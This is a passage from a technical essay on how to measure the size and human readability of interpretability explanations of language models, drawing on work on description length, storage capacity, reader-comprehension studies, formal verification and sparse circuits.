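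Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone invents a separate piece for every training example and chooses its weights to give exactly the right output for that example. Only one piece would be active at a time, but the pieces would amount to a giant lookup table and reveal nothing about the model. To rule this out, the method trains the pieces so that removing any combination of unneeded ones leaves the output nearly the same. This worked only partly. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, and a 320-step search produced 40.2.

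The method also needs a second network to choose the pieces for each input. Based on its published dimensions, this network has about 400 million weights in its eight layers, six times as many as the model it helps to explain. Anyone who wants the list of pieces for a new input has to run this network, though it isn't needed to read a finished list.

### Bits and the language they are in

Description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in an agreed language, puts code, tables, labels and diagrams on one scale. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give a small example. A classifier takes 64 numbers and gives scores for two animals and two colours. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in a diagram of the classifier. One box with 256 weights, a wire in and a wire out costs

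$$3 \times 16 + 256 \times 8 = 2{,}096 \text{ bits.}$$

A diagram that separates the animal calculation from the colour calculation has nine boxes and wires but only 200 weights, and takes 1,744 bits to describe. It is more informative than a diagram that combines the two calculations, and its description is shorter.

The number of bits assigned to each box or wire can change which diagram is shorter, although Gauderis and colleagues say the exact number matters less than that comparison. At 80 bits per box or wire, the single box takes 2,288 bits, fewer than the 2,320 for the more informative diagram.

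They also count the work of connecting each box to ideas the reader already has, which varies from reader to reader. A vague label can make this work look small. For example, "a mathematical function" correctly describes every box, so they require each label to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the box does.

The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, restate a standard result about it. If $K_1(x)$ and $K_2(x)$ are the complexities of $x$ in two programming languages, then

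$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C,$$

where $C$ depends on the languages but not on $x$. This settles the matter for very large objects, but not for an explanation short enough to read. If one language had GPT-2 as a built-in command, a complete copy of the model would take a few bytes in that language and many megabytes in ordinary Python. The theorem allows this, because $C$ can be that large. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity either, so in practice a figure in bits is the length of the shortest description anyone has found so far.

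### A rule for counting hidden content

Python with extra libraries is, in effect, a different language from plain Python. When Hayes and colleagues had Claude write programs for attention heads, the programs could use NumPy for arithmetic, the language-processing libraries spaCy and NLTK, and a set of ready-made helper functions. spaCy finds grammatical links with a parser, a neural network that its developers trained on text. A ten-line program that calls the parser to find a verb's subject therefore doesn't explain how to find one. The program may be enough for someone who wants to know which words a head attends to, but it doesn't show how GPT-2 recognises subjects, because it uses another trained network for that step.

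Text descriptions leave out even more. Paulo and Belrose turned the descriptions into activations using Llama 3 8B, which has 50 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M and about 1,700 times as many as the MLP they were explaining. Human readers also supply missing knowledge, so "Names of European rivers" is a short description only for someone who already knows the rivers. Information theorists write $K(x \mid y)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ given $y$. The size of every explanation is conditional in this way, so the tester has to say what $y$ is.

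A reasonable rule is to count everything the explanation needs to turn an input into an output, except tools the tester listed before the search for an explanation began.

| What the explanation uses | What to count |
|---|---|
| Program text | Its characters, after a standard tool has laid out the code |
| Basic language functions and arithmetic libraries | Nothing, if they were on the list |
| Libraries with trained models or word lists | Their full size, once, however many programs call them |
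| Tables | The number of entries times the bits per entry |
| Constants | The bits needed for the precision given |
| A language model that applies the descriptions | Its weights, on a separate line, with its score when the descriptions are shuffled |
| Parts of the original model that still run | Their weights, listed as unexplained |

The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, can be left out of the explanation's size because the model and the explanation both need it. The size of the language model that applies the descriptions is reported separately because its billions of weights would otherwise make up nearly all of the total. Shuffling the descriptions, so that each unit gets another unit's description, shows how much they contribute. If the score hardly falls, most of the performance came from something other than the descriptions.

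Under this rule, the text of the attention programs is fairly small. Claude wrote about 3.5 million tokens to produce just under 4,000 candidate programs, or roughly 900 tokens each. The small GPT-2 has 144 heads, so describing them takes at most 144 programs, or about half a megabyte of text. Recording which of the library's 1,664 programs goes with each head adds less than 200 bytes. The weights that compute the attention patterns of all 144 heads take up about 28 megabytes at 16 bits each. The programs are much smaller than that, even if they fit many heads badly, but the parser's size has to be added to the half megabyte.

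### Algorithm and stored knowledge

A single total can still mislead because it combines a program's logic with the data it looks up, which a reader uses differently. For example, a program that completes sentences such as "Anya Forger was born on" might use a few lines of code to find the name and look it up in a table of a million birthdays. Someone who has read those lines and three rows of the table understands how the program works. They would learn only more birthdays from the other rows.

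A rough way to separate stored knowledge from the algorithm is to look at which answers change when an entry is altered. A date is stored knowledge because altering it changes the answer about one person, while the rule for finding the name is part of the algorithm because altering it changes the answers about everyone. Some cases fall in between. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model which gives the value of $2^{100}$ may have memorised its 31 digits or may have calculated them. They measure memorisation by comparing the model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 500 bits to encode a passage and the smaller model needs only 380, they count the 120-bit difference as the smaller model's memory of that passage.

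Reporting the sizes of the algorithm and the tables separately would let readers judge each and see whether the difficult parts of an explanation had been moved into a table. A program with 200 lines of code and 40 megabytes of tables could be an excellent account of a model that stores many facts, or it could equally be the model's weights with a short program to run them. To tell which, someone has to check whether each entry in a sample of the tables means something by itself.

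### How much GPT-2 could store

Nobody has listed the facts stored in the small GPT-2, but experiments on storage capacity suggest how long the list could be. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, about 48 bits of information in total. Allen-Zhu and Li used how well a model predicted these facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across many sizes and designs.

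At 2 bits for each of its 124 million parameters, the small GPT-2 could store

$$124 \text{ million} \times 2 = 248 \text{ million bits} = 31 \text{ megabytes},$$

which is enough for the details of about five million of these invented people. At one byte per character, 31 megabytes would fill 775,000 lines of 40 characters.

Other experiments give different figures. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers trained to memorise random labels. The table applies each figure to the small GPT-2.

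| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Megabytes | Lines of 40 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 12 | 300,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 15.5 | 390,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 31 | 775,000 |
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 56 | 1.4 million |
| The weights themselves, at 16 bits | 16 | 248 | 6.2 million |

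These are estimates of how much GPT-2 could store, and it may store much less. It learned from web pages, where many facts appear only a few times among a lot of other text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk, and showed each fact 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. GPT-2 also uses some of its capacity for grammar and other general patterns. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise it until they reach capacity, then start to replace memorised details with patterns.

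To estimate how much a model learned, Finzi and colleagues take its loss on each new batch of text during training, subtract the finished model's loss on the same text, and add up the differences. For example, if a model trains on a billion tokens and the average difference is 0.1 nats (0.144 bits) per token, the total is 144 million bits, or 18 megabytes. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a total of this kind sets an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. The true length may be well below this limit, since a more careful method that Finzi and colleagues tested usually gave results several times smaller.

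Readable text, however, would need more than 775,000 lines to hold 248 million bits of information. The line "Anya Briar Forger, born 2 October 1996" takes up 38 bytes but contains only about 43 bits of information, 27 for choosing the name from 160 million possibilities and 16 for the date. At that rate, 248 million bits would fill nearly six million lines.

These figures make a single limit on the number of lines hard to defend. Suppose a tester allows 10,000 lines of 40 characters, including tables. That is 3.2 million bits, about 1.3% of GPT-2's estimated capacity at 2 bits per parameter. If GPT-2 uses even a tenth of its estimated capacity for separate facts, no explanation within the limit can include them all, even if its author fully understands the algorithm. But if tables don't count, a file of the model's weights would pass as an explanation. The tester therefore needs one limit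 for the algorithm and a much looser one for the tables.

### The length of the program and the length of its run

All of these sizes apply to something written down. The researcher who objected to Bushnaq's car blueprint thought that understanding a model instead means compressing its trace, the record of every operation it performs on all its training text. On this view, a frame-by-frame account of a moving Corolla would eventually convince the 17th-century scholar that such a machine is possible, as long as the scholar knew that sparks form and petrol burns. The remaining problem would be holding the whole account in mind at once. For neural networks, the equivalent background knowledge is arithmetic, which everyone already has.

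The idea of measuring an explanation by the number of operations needed to check it comes from Gross and colleagues' work on proofs about a model's accuracy. For a small model that finds the largest of four numbers, a proof that ran every possible input took about $2^{47}$ operations to check. A proof that used some knowledge of the model's structure took about $2^{25}$, four million times fewer, although it guaranteed a slightly lower accuracy. If proofs were measured by lines of source code instead, the first would probably count as smaller, even though it uses no understanding of the model, because "try every input and count the right answers" takes little code.

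A program called Rule 30 makes a good test of the argument. It starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and repeatedly replaces every cell using one line of Python:

`new = left ^ (centre | right)`

Under Rule 30, a cell's new value is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. The rule takes a minute to learn, but nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting a row many steps ahead. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps on a row of 64 cells. The models made no progress on Rule 30 but kept improving on Rule 54, which is just as short.

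Rule 30 is about as well understood as a program can be if we measure explanations by source length, but it is hardly understood at all if we measure them by trace length, because the only known way to find the result is to carry out all 3,072 cell updates for each starting row. Measuring by trace length seems closer to what Bushnaq wanted. If GPT-4 turned out to be a one-line rule repeated a trillion times, Bushnaq would have a Python program that talks but still wouldn't know why it does.

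Like Rule 30, a sorting program has a short source and an enormous trace, since there are so many lists to sort. But a few sentences can prove that the sorting program works for every list, so its trace compresses well, a difference from Rule 30 that source length alone would not reveal.

But the trace has drawbacks as a measure of size. For the small GPT-2, a billion tokens would produce a record of about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and nobody knows how far an argument covering many inputs at once could shorten it. Stored facts limit how short it can get, because an argument that the model gets five million birthdays right has to cover each one. The trace also measures what it takes to be sure of the model's behaviour on every input, which is more than someone needs in order to learn how an induction head works.

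In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues shorten the description of the weights used on each input, but they call this a proxy for their actual goal, a short description of the computation itself. They have no general measure of how simple a computation is. Finzi and colleagues compare the lengths only of programs that finish within a time limit. A tester can also account for running time by reporting the number of operations per token alongside the size of the code and tables, so that a short program that runs for a very long time is not mistaken for a simple one.

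## How much code or structure a person can follow

A tester who has chosen a unit of size must also set a limit. To justify a limit of, say, 10,000 lines, they would have to show that readers can use explanations shorter than that but not longer ones. The closest experiments used decision trees, short lists of rules and single lines of Java, so they can't establish the limit. But they show what makes an explanation hard to use and how to test whether someone has followed one.

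### What a reader should be able to do

Readers can think they understand an explanation when they don't, so a test needs questions with checkable answers. A reader might predict the model's output on new inputs, work out what a change to the model would do, or find a fault the tester planted.

In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2025) arranged questions like these into five levels of understanding an algorithm. One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division with remainders. The last column of the table applies the same levels to a three-line program for finding the most frequent character in a string, which Huang and colleagues extracted from a small transformer.

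| Level | What the reader does | Euclid's algorithm | The three-line program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works out a simple case | Find the divisor for 24 and 15 | Give the answer for "b a b c b" |
| 2 | Shows each step | Show the steps for 462 and 948 | Show the frequencies and scores for a longer string |
| 3 | Writes instructions for any input | Write the program | Write the program |
| 4 | Finds an example with a given property, or explains the algorithm to a given audience | Which number below 55 needs the most steps when paired with 55? | Find a string that produces a tie |
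| 5 | Works out the effect of a change | Does doubling the larger number always add steps? | Find a string whose answer changes if the last character counts three times |

The level 4 answer for Euclid's algorithm is 34, which takes eight divisions. A reader could find it by trying all 54 numbers, but one who sees that the algorithm is slowest when each number goes into the previous one only once can find it much faster. For the three-line program, "a a b" is a good level 5 answer because the change turns the result from a to b.

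Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could pass the first three levels. Anyone with a model's weights and a computer could pass them too, so a test made up only of prediction questions has to stop readers from running the explanation on a computer. Even then, the test should include questions from the higher levels.

Thirty-four students answered questions based on the scale. The analysis covered 23 of them, leaving out those who said they didn't understand the algorithm or who skipped most of the questions. Scores fell from each level to the next. Doctoral students did better than undergraduates on levels 4 and 5, with no clear difference on the first three. This is some evidence that the higher levels measure more than the ability to follow instructions, but it comes from very few students and from two algorithms that are standard in computer science courses.

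### Running small models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out the output of three kinds of small model: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A neural network repeats the multiplying and adding in stages. Participants ran each model on one set of numbers, then worked out what the output would be if one of the numbers changed. The researchers analysed answers from the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

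| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If everyone who couldn't do the calculation guessed, the neural network's 60% means that only about 20% of participants could do it. On the changed input, participants could see their earlier working but had no boxes for a new calculation, and their answers about the network were not reliably better than guessing.

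Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performed. One route through an example tree took 17 operations and a longer route took 32. People's accuracy fell as the count rose for decision trees, but there was no clear trend for the other models. The researchers suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. Only the neural networks needed that many, so something else about the networks may have caused the difficulty.

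At one operation per second without a break, a person would need nearly eight years to work through the 248 million operations the small GPT-2 performs for a single token. But running a model by hand tests only the lowest levels of Reid and Vempala's scale. Someone can understand Euclid's algorithm and still make mistakes dividing 50-digit numbers. Slack and colleagues consider a model uninterpretable if people fail their tasks. This makes sense for their example of a defence lawyer checking a client's risk score, but it is too strict for someone who wants to know how a language model works.

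### New concepts and extra lines

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the explanation itself. They wrote short lists of rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would change the recommendation. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions.

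Each new concept in the rules added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra line added about one second. A limit on the number of lines would miss this difference. The difference matters for circuits because the reader has to learn a label for every feature, so a diagram of 40 features might be harder to follow than 100 lines of ordinary code.

Giving a concept a name and defining it on a separate line made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than spelling it out inside the rules. Programmers usually expect the opposite. But every question involved a new alien with new rules, so participants could never reuse a concept they had learned. In a long explanation that uses the same concept 50 times, a name would probably save time.

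None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules made people slower instead of less accurate. Their longest list had only ten lines, so the experiment can't show where people would start to fail.

### When seeing the workings hides a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether simpler and more transparent models help people predict a model's outputs and catch its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants saw its formula. Everyone got the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

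People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's output. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula did worst, even compared with those who saw no formula. Having eight numbers to multiply and add apparently made the output harder to predict.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's detail distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In a later experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula also did better when they had to make their own estimate before seeing the model.

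The participants who were best at predicting the model on ordinary apartments were not the best at noticing where it went wrong. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a language model safe by reading an explanation of it. A tester who cares about rare failures therefore has to test separately whether readers can spot the model's mistakes, and should ask them what they expect the model to do before showing them the explanation.

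### From small models to language models

The numbers in these experiments don't carry over to language models. Most participants were members of the public paid a few dollars for less than an hour's work. Interpretability researchers have years of training and far more time. Gao's group, for example, spent about a researcher-day on each of its sparse circuits. The experiments also used inputs with plain meanings, such as the number of bathrooms, whereas the label on a feature in a language model may be vague or wrong.

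Readers can sometimes predict a language model's output from their own knowledge of the language. Anyone who speaks English can complete the sentence about Mary and John without knowing anything about GPT-2. Slack and colleagues invented their data, and Lage and colleagues invented their aliens, so that participants had to rely on the model or the rules in front of them. A test with a language model needs a group that answers the same questions without the explanation, and it should include cases where the model does something a sensible person wouldn't expect.

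The general patterns seem more likely to carry over. There is no obvious reason why people would find new concepts easy to absorb, or extra detail less distracting, when the model is a thousand times larger.

### Reading code

How quickly a person can follow an explanation written as a program depends on how quickly they can read code. Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan, in *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?*, gave programmers single lines of Java and asked what each line would compute. They wrote each line in two ways that meant the same thing, such as `a + b` and `b + a`, and used a language model to measure which version was more surprising. Surprisal is the model's total loss on the text, so in bits it equals the text's length after ideal compression with that model. The study is therefore a small test of whether description length predicts how hard code is to read.

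More surprising code takes people slightly longer to understand. The 111 programmers in the analysis took an average of 23.3 seconds to answer correctly on the more surprising version and 21.8 on the other, a difference of about 7%. The effect on accuracy was inconclusive. For some lines, the less surprising version was much harder to understand. In the most extreme case, removing the first pair of parentheses from `return (2.0 / sampleSize) * (prediction - lb);` made the line both shorter and less surprising, but correct answers fell from 93% to 57%. Someone trying to meet a tight limit on characters or bits would remove those parentheses.

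At about 22 seconds per line, a person could work through roughly 160 lines an hour, so a program at the 10,000-line limit would take about 62 hours to read. This pace is only a rough guide. It is probably too slow for skimming familiar code and too fast for a long program, where the reader has to remember what earlier lines did.

A person can read every line of a program and still not be sure what it does. Engineers have proved mathematically that seL4, the kernel (core program) of an operating system, meets its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, which one person could read in about 54 hours at the same pace. The verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The kernel is much smaller than most operating systems, and its developers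 wrote it for people to read. An explanation of a language model that had to rule out every rare failure could easily need more work per line.

### What one person can hold and what a team can maintain

Lage and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's argument that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. An item can be large if the reader already knows it. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to most people, but three to someone who recognises the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA. Nobody can hold 10,000 lines of code in mind, but an experienced reader can hold a few familiar parts and look up the details when necessary.

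A team can follow much more code or structure than one person can, as long as each member can work on one part without knowing all the others. CPython, the program that runs most Python code, has hundreds of thousands of lines of C, and volunteers and paid developers have maintained it for decades. A team can also find faults that the author missed. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians spent months checking it, and one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap, which Wiles needed another year to repair.

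A team can maintain a program without understanding everything it does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, used AI agents to examine CPython's functions and produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs were minor, but about 55 could crash Python or corrupt its memory. Many involved unusual situations, such as an object that changes a dictionary while the dictionary is searching for it. CPython's developers understand it well enough to add features and fix problems. Understanding GPT-2 that well would be impressive, but it would not be enough to rule out rare dangerous behaviour.

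The team approach also works only if the explanation can be divided. Python's developers divided the program into parts, but nobody did this for GPT-2, where every component reads from and adds to the same running total. A team might understand each of 50 circuits and still be unable to predict what happens when ten of them are active together. A tester could check for this by giving each reader one part and a short summary of the rest, then asking the group questions that involve several parts.

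### AI systems as readers

AI systems can already read and check far more code than any team of people. Andrews and Zhang used AI agents to rewrite CPython functions in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. For each function, one agent wrote the Lean copy and tested it against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026 the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython.

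*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a larger project. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a headline figure of 180 million lines for the proofs. At 160 lines an hour, one person would need more than 500 working years to read them.

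Nobody has to read the proofs to trust them, because a much smaller program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People still need to read the statement of what Claude proved, which is narrower than "these libraries are safe". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specific ways of running the libraries, on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of a computer. Within those limits, the programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail their own internal checks, but they could still have other bugs.

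There is a good case for counting this as understanding. Reid and Vempala define understanding by what a reader can do, and even GPT-4 scored close to doctoral students on their questions. Newer systems find faults that human maintainers missed for years. Claude also can't have produced its proofs by trying every input, because there are about $2^{512{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs under 64 megabytes. The proofs must rely on how the programs work, and Gross and colleagues look for the same thing when they treat a short proof as a sign of understanding. People already rely on colleagues to understand parts of a system that they haven't read themselves, and relying on an AI system could be similar. In *PDD Kit*, Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026) propose this division of labour for software, with people deciding what a program should do and proofs replacing most of the line-by-line checking.

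The case against starts from the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing why. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude turned a simplified version of Wiles's 129-page proof into 13 million lines of Lean. A mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true would still read the version written for people, and Anthropic says that formal proofs shouldn't replace such versions. The same difficulty arose before language models with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that its 1976 proof was the first of a major theorem to rely on computer calculation. A machine-checked version of about 60,000 lines removed doubts about correctness in 2005, but the argument was still too long for a person to take in.

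A proof also covers only what somebody thought to specify. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and assumptions. "This program never reads outside its memory" has a precise definition, but nobody has one for "this model is not scheming". Researchers want explanations in large part to work out what to look for.

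The most serious objection is that an AI reader would make the test too easy. Given the TinyStories model's 21 million weights and a computer, a capable system could answer questions about the model by running it and experimenting on it. The weights file would then count as an explanation, and no limit on size would mean anything. The reader would also be a model that nobody understands. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that when AI agents write programs, people are left with a gap in their understanding of those programs. Using another AI system to read the programs can make them more reliable without closing that gap.

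Whether a person needs to be able to follow an explanation depends on what it is for. If somebody can state the feared failure precisely, a checked proof that it can't happen is better than a human reader's confidence. For scientific insight, or for deciding which failures to worry about, a person has to be able to follow at least a summary. AI systems can still find the explanation, check it against the model and condense it, but people should then be tested on the condensed version.

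### Testing readers and setting a limit

A reasonable test would divide readers at random into three groups. The first gets the explanation, the second gets a false explanation of the same length and style, and the third gets none. All groups answer the same questions about new inputs, changes to the model and planted faults, with the same time limit and without running any code. If the false explanation helps as much as the real one, readers are probably relying on what they already know about language.

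The tester needs about 150 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% correct. If each reader answers many questions, the tester needs more, because one person's answers tend to be similar in quality. Ten researchers per group, each answering 20 questions, might be just enough. That is a lot of work for a routine check but reasonable for a claim to have explained a language model.

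The same method could provide evidence for a limit on size. The tester would give different readers versions of one explanation with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lines, and see where the extra detail stops helping or starts to do harm. The limit would probably depend on how many new concepts the explanation introduces and how cleanly it divides into parts, so a limit found for one kind of explanation might not apply to another.

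Until somebody runs this test, 10,000 lines is defensible only as a limit on reading time, about eight working days, used to screen out explanations that nobody is likely to finish. An explanation whose readers pass the test shouldn't be rejected for its length, even if it runs to 15,000 lines. A 500-line explanation still fails if its readers do no better than people who never saw it.

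## Weighing lost performance against size

Several explanations of the same model might help readers, and the longer ones usually lose less performance. To choose between them, a tester needs a rule for trading size against lost performance. Three rules are in common use, and they can lead to different choices.

Suppose three groups each write a program to replace a language model that is the size of the small GPT-2 and has a loss of 3.00 nats per token on some held-out text. The programs are all code, with no tables, at 40 characters a line. No real explanation of a language model is nearly as good as these programs.

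| Program | Size | Lines | Loss (nats) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 MB | 10,000 | 3.20 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 1.4 MB | 35,000 | 3.10 | 0.10 |
| Long | 2.4 MB | 60,000 | 3.09 | 0.09 |

One rule is to set a limit on acceptable loss and choose the smallest program within it. A limit of 0.15 nats gives the medium program, and a limit of 0.25 nats gives the short one.

Another approach is to draw the frontier, which is the set of explanations that nobody can make smaller without losing more performance. All three programs are on it. A fourth program with 2 MB of code and a loss of 3.15 would not be, because the medium program is smaller and has a lower loss. Drawing the frontier rules out programs like the fourth, but it gives no way to choose among the other three.

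The last rule converts each program's size and loss into bits, adds them, and selects the program with the smallest total. It selects the short program for 10 million tokens of text and the long program for a billion tokens.

### Fixing the loss first

Gauderis and colleagues, who measured their classifier diagrams in bits, recommend fixing the loss. The user chooses a way to measure error and a tolerance $\epsilon$. From the explanation of each component $f$, somebody must be able to reconstruct what that component does, and the reconstruction $\hat f$ must be within the tolerance. Among the explanations $E$ that pass, the user takes the one with the shortest description $L(E)$:

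$$\text{minimise } L(E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(f, \hat f) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every component } f.$$

Weighing lost performance against explanation size is a rate-distortion problem, a kind of problem studied in the theory of lossy compression. Saving a photograph as a JPEG poses a similar problem. The user chooses a quality, and the software makes the file as small as it can at that quality.

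They considered the sum and rejected it because it was designed for learning from noisy data. A scientist who fits a curve to measurements doesn't know how much of the remaining error is noise, and uses the sum to decide when to stop adding detail. A researcher who explains a neural network has its exact weights, so none of the error is noise. The researcher can measure what an explanation leaves out and decide whether it matters. This is a good reason to do without the sum, but it doesn't help researchers choose $\epsilon$ or decide whether to measure the error on ordinary text, on one task or on altered activations.

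Their classifier of animals and colours shows how the tolerance works. Besides the diagrams of 2,096 and 1,744 bits, they drew one of 1,824 bits, in which an intermediate result from the animal calculation also feeds into the colour calculation. Cutting that wire gives the 1,744-bit diagram. The user should take the shorter diagram if the cut changes the colour calculation by less than $\epsilon$, and keep the longer one, which takes 80 more bits, if the change is larger.

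Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that setting a tolerance for each component has a drawback. If a model spreads one mechanism over two layers, an explanation that has to match each layer separately can't merge the two halves. A tolerance on the whole model's output would allow the merger, but then the parts of the explanation wouldn't have to correspond to particular parts of the model.

Small errors in the components can also add up. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated weight matrices (tables of a model's weights) as products of two matrices made up mostly of zeros. Replacing a single matrix in GPT-2 this way barely changed the loss. When they replaced all 48 matrices in its layers, the loss was 3.90 nats, and it fell to 3.44 only after they retrained the nonzero weights. They retrained the weights to predict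 text, not to match GPT-2's outputs, so the lower loss is weaker evidence that the replacement works the way GPT-2 does. A tester who sets a tolerance for each component therefore also needs a tolerance for the whole model.

Yan and colleagues also fixed the loss when they compared their method with others, comparing circuit sizes only if the replacement models' losses were within 0.001 nats of each other before pruning. Their circuits needed fewer connections than circuits built from transcoders. But they had also tried a setting with more zeros, which lost slightly more performance and gave even smaller circuits. A comparison at one fixed loss would have left out that setting.

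The invented programs show the same weakness. A tester with a limit of 0.10 nats chooses the medium program, and a tester with a limit of 0.09 chooses the long one. For a difference of 0.01 nats, the second tester's readers have to read 25,000 more lines, which takes about 156 hours at the earlier pace of 160 lines an hour. Neither tester would learn this from the winning program alone.

### Drawing the frontier

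The best-known frontier comes from work on building models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one idea over many neurons.

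The models learned from Python code that versions of GPT-4 had written. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task. It learned which nodes to keep and replaced every other node with its average over the pretraining text. A node is a single neuron, attention channel, or place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The target was usually a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right completion a probability of about 86%. Circuit size was the number of edges, which are the nonzero weights connecting the circuit's nodes, averaged over the 20 tasks.

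To draw the frontier, the researchers repeated the pruning for a range of target losses, in a sparse model and in a dense (ordinary) model with the same pretraining loss. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on the choice of target, which a comparison at 0.15 alone couldn't have shown. Removing a circuit's nodes while keeping the rest of the model also badly damaged performance on the circuit's task.

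However, the edge count seems to leave out a table that anyone running the explanation needs. Gao and colleagues gave each model a full table of how likely each token is to follow each other token, so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to store this information. The table is easy to understand, but with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries.

### Two circuits that people could read

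The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Understanding those components on all text would also require explaining the other 32.

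Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. This suggests two ways to make the model fail. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two in 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. Extra opening brackets in a comment should make it close a flat list with two. Both attacks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them on the full model. The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability.

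These attacks are better evidence of understanding than a task loss of 0.15, because the researchers used the explanation to predict mistakes on inputs it was not built from. The size of the bracket circuit is less certain. Their simplified drawing has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but to make it they manually removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. The parts they left out had 1,217 edges.

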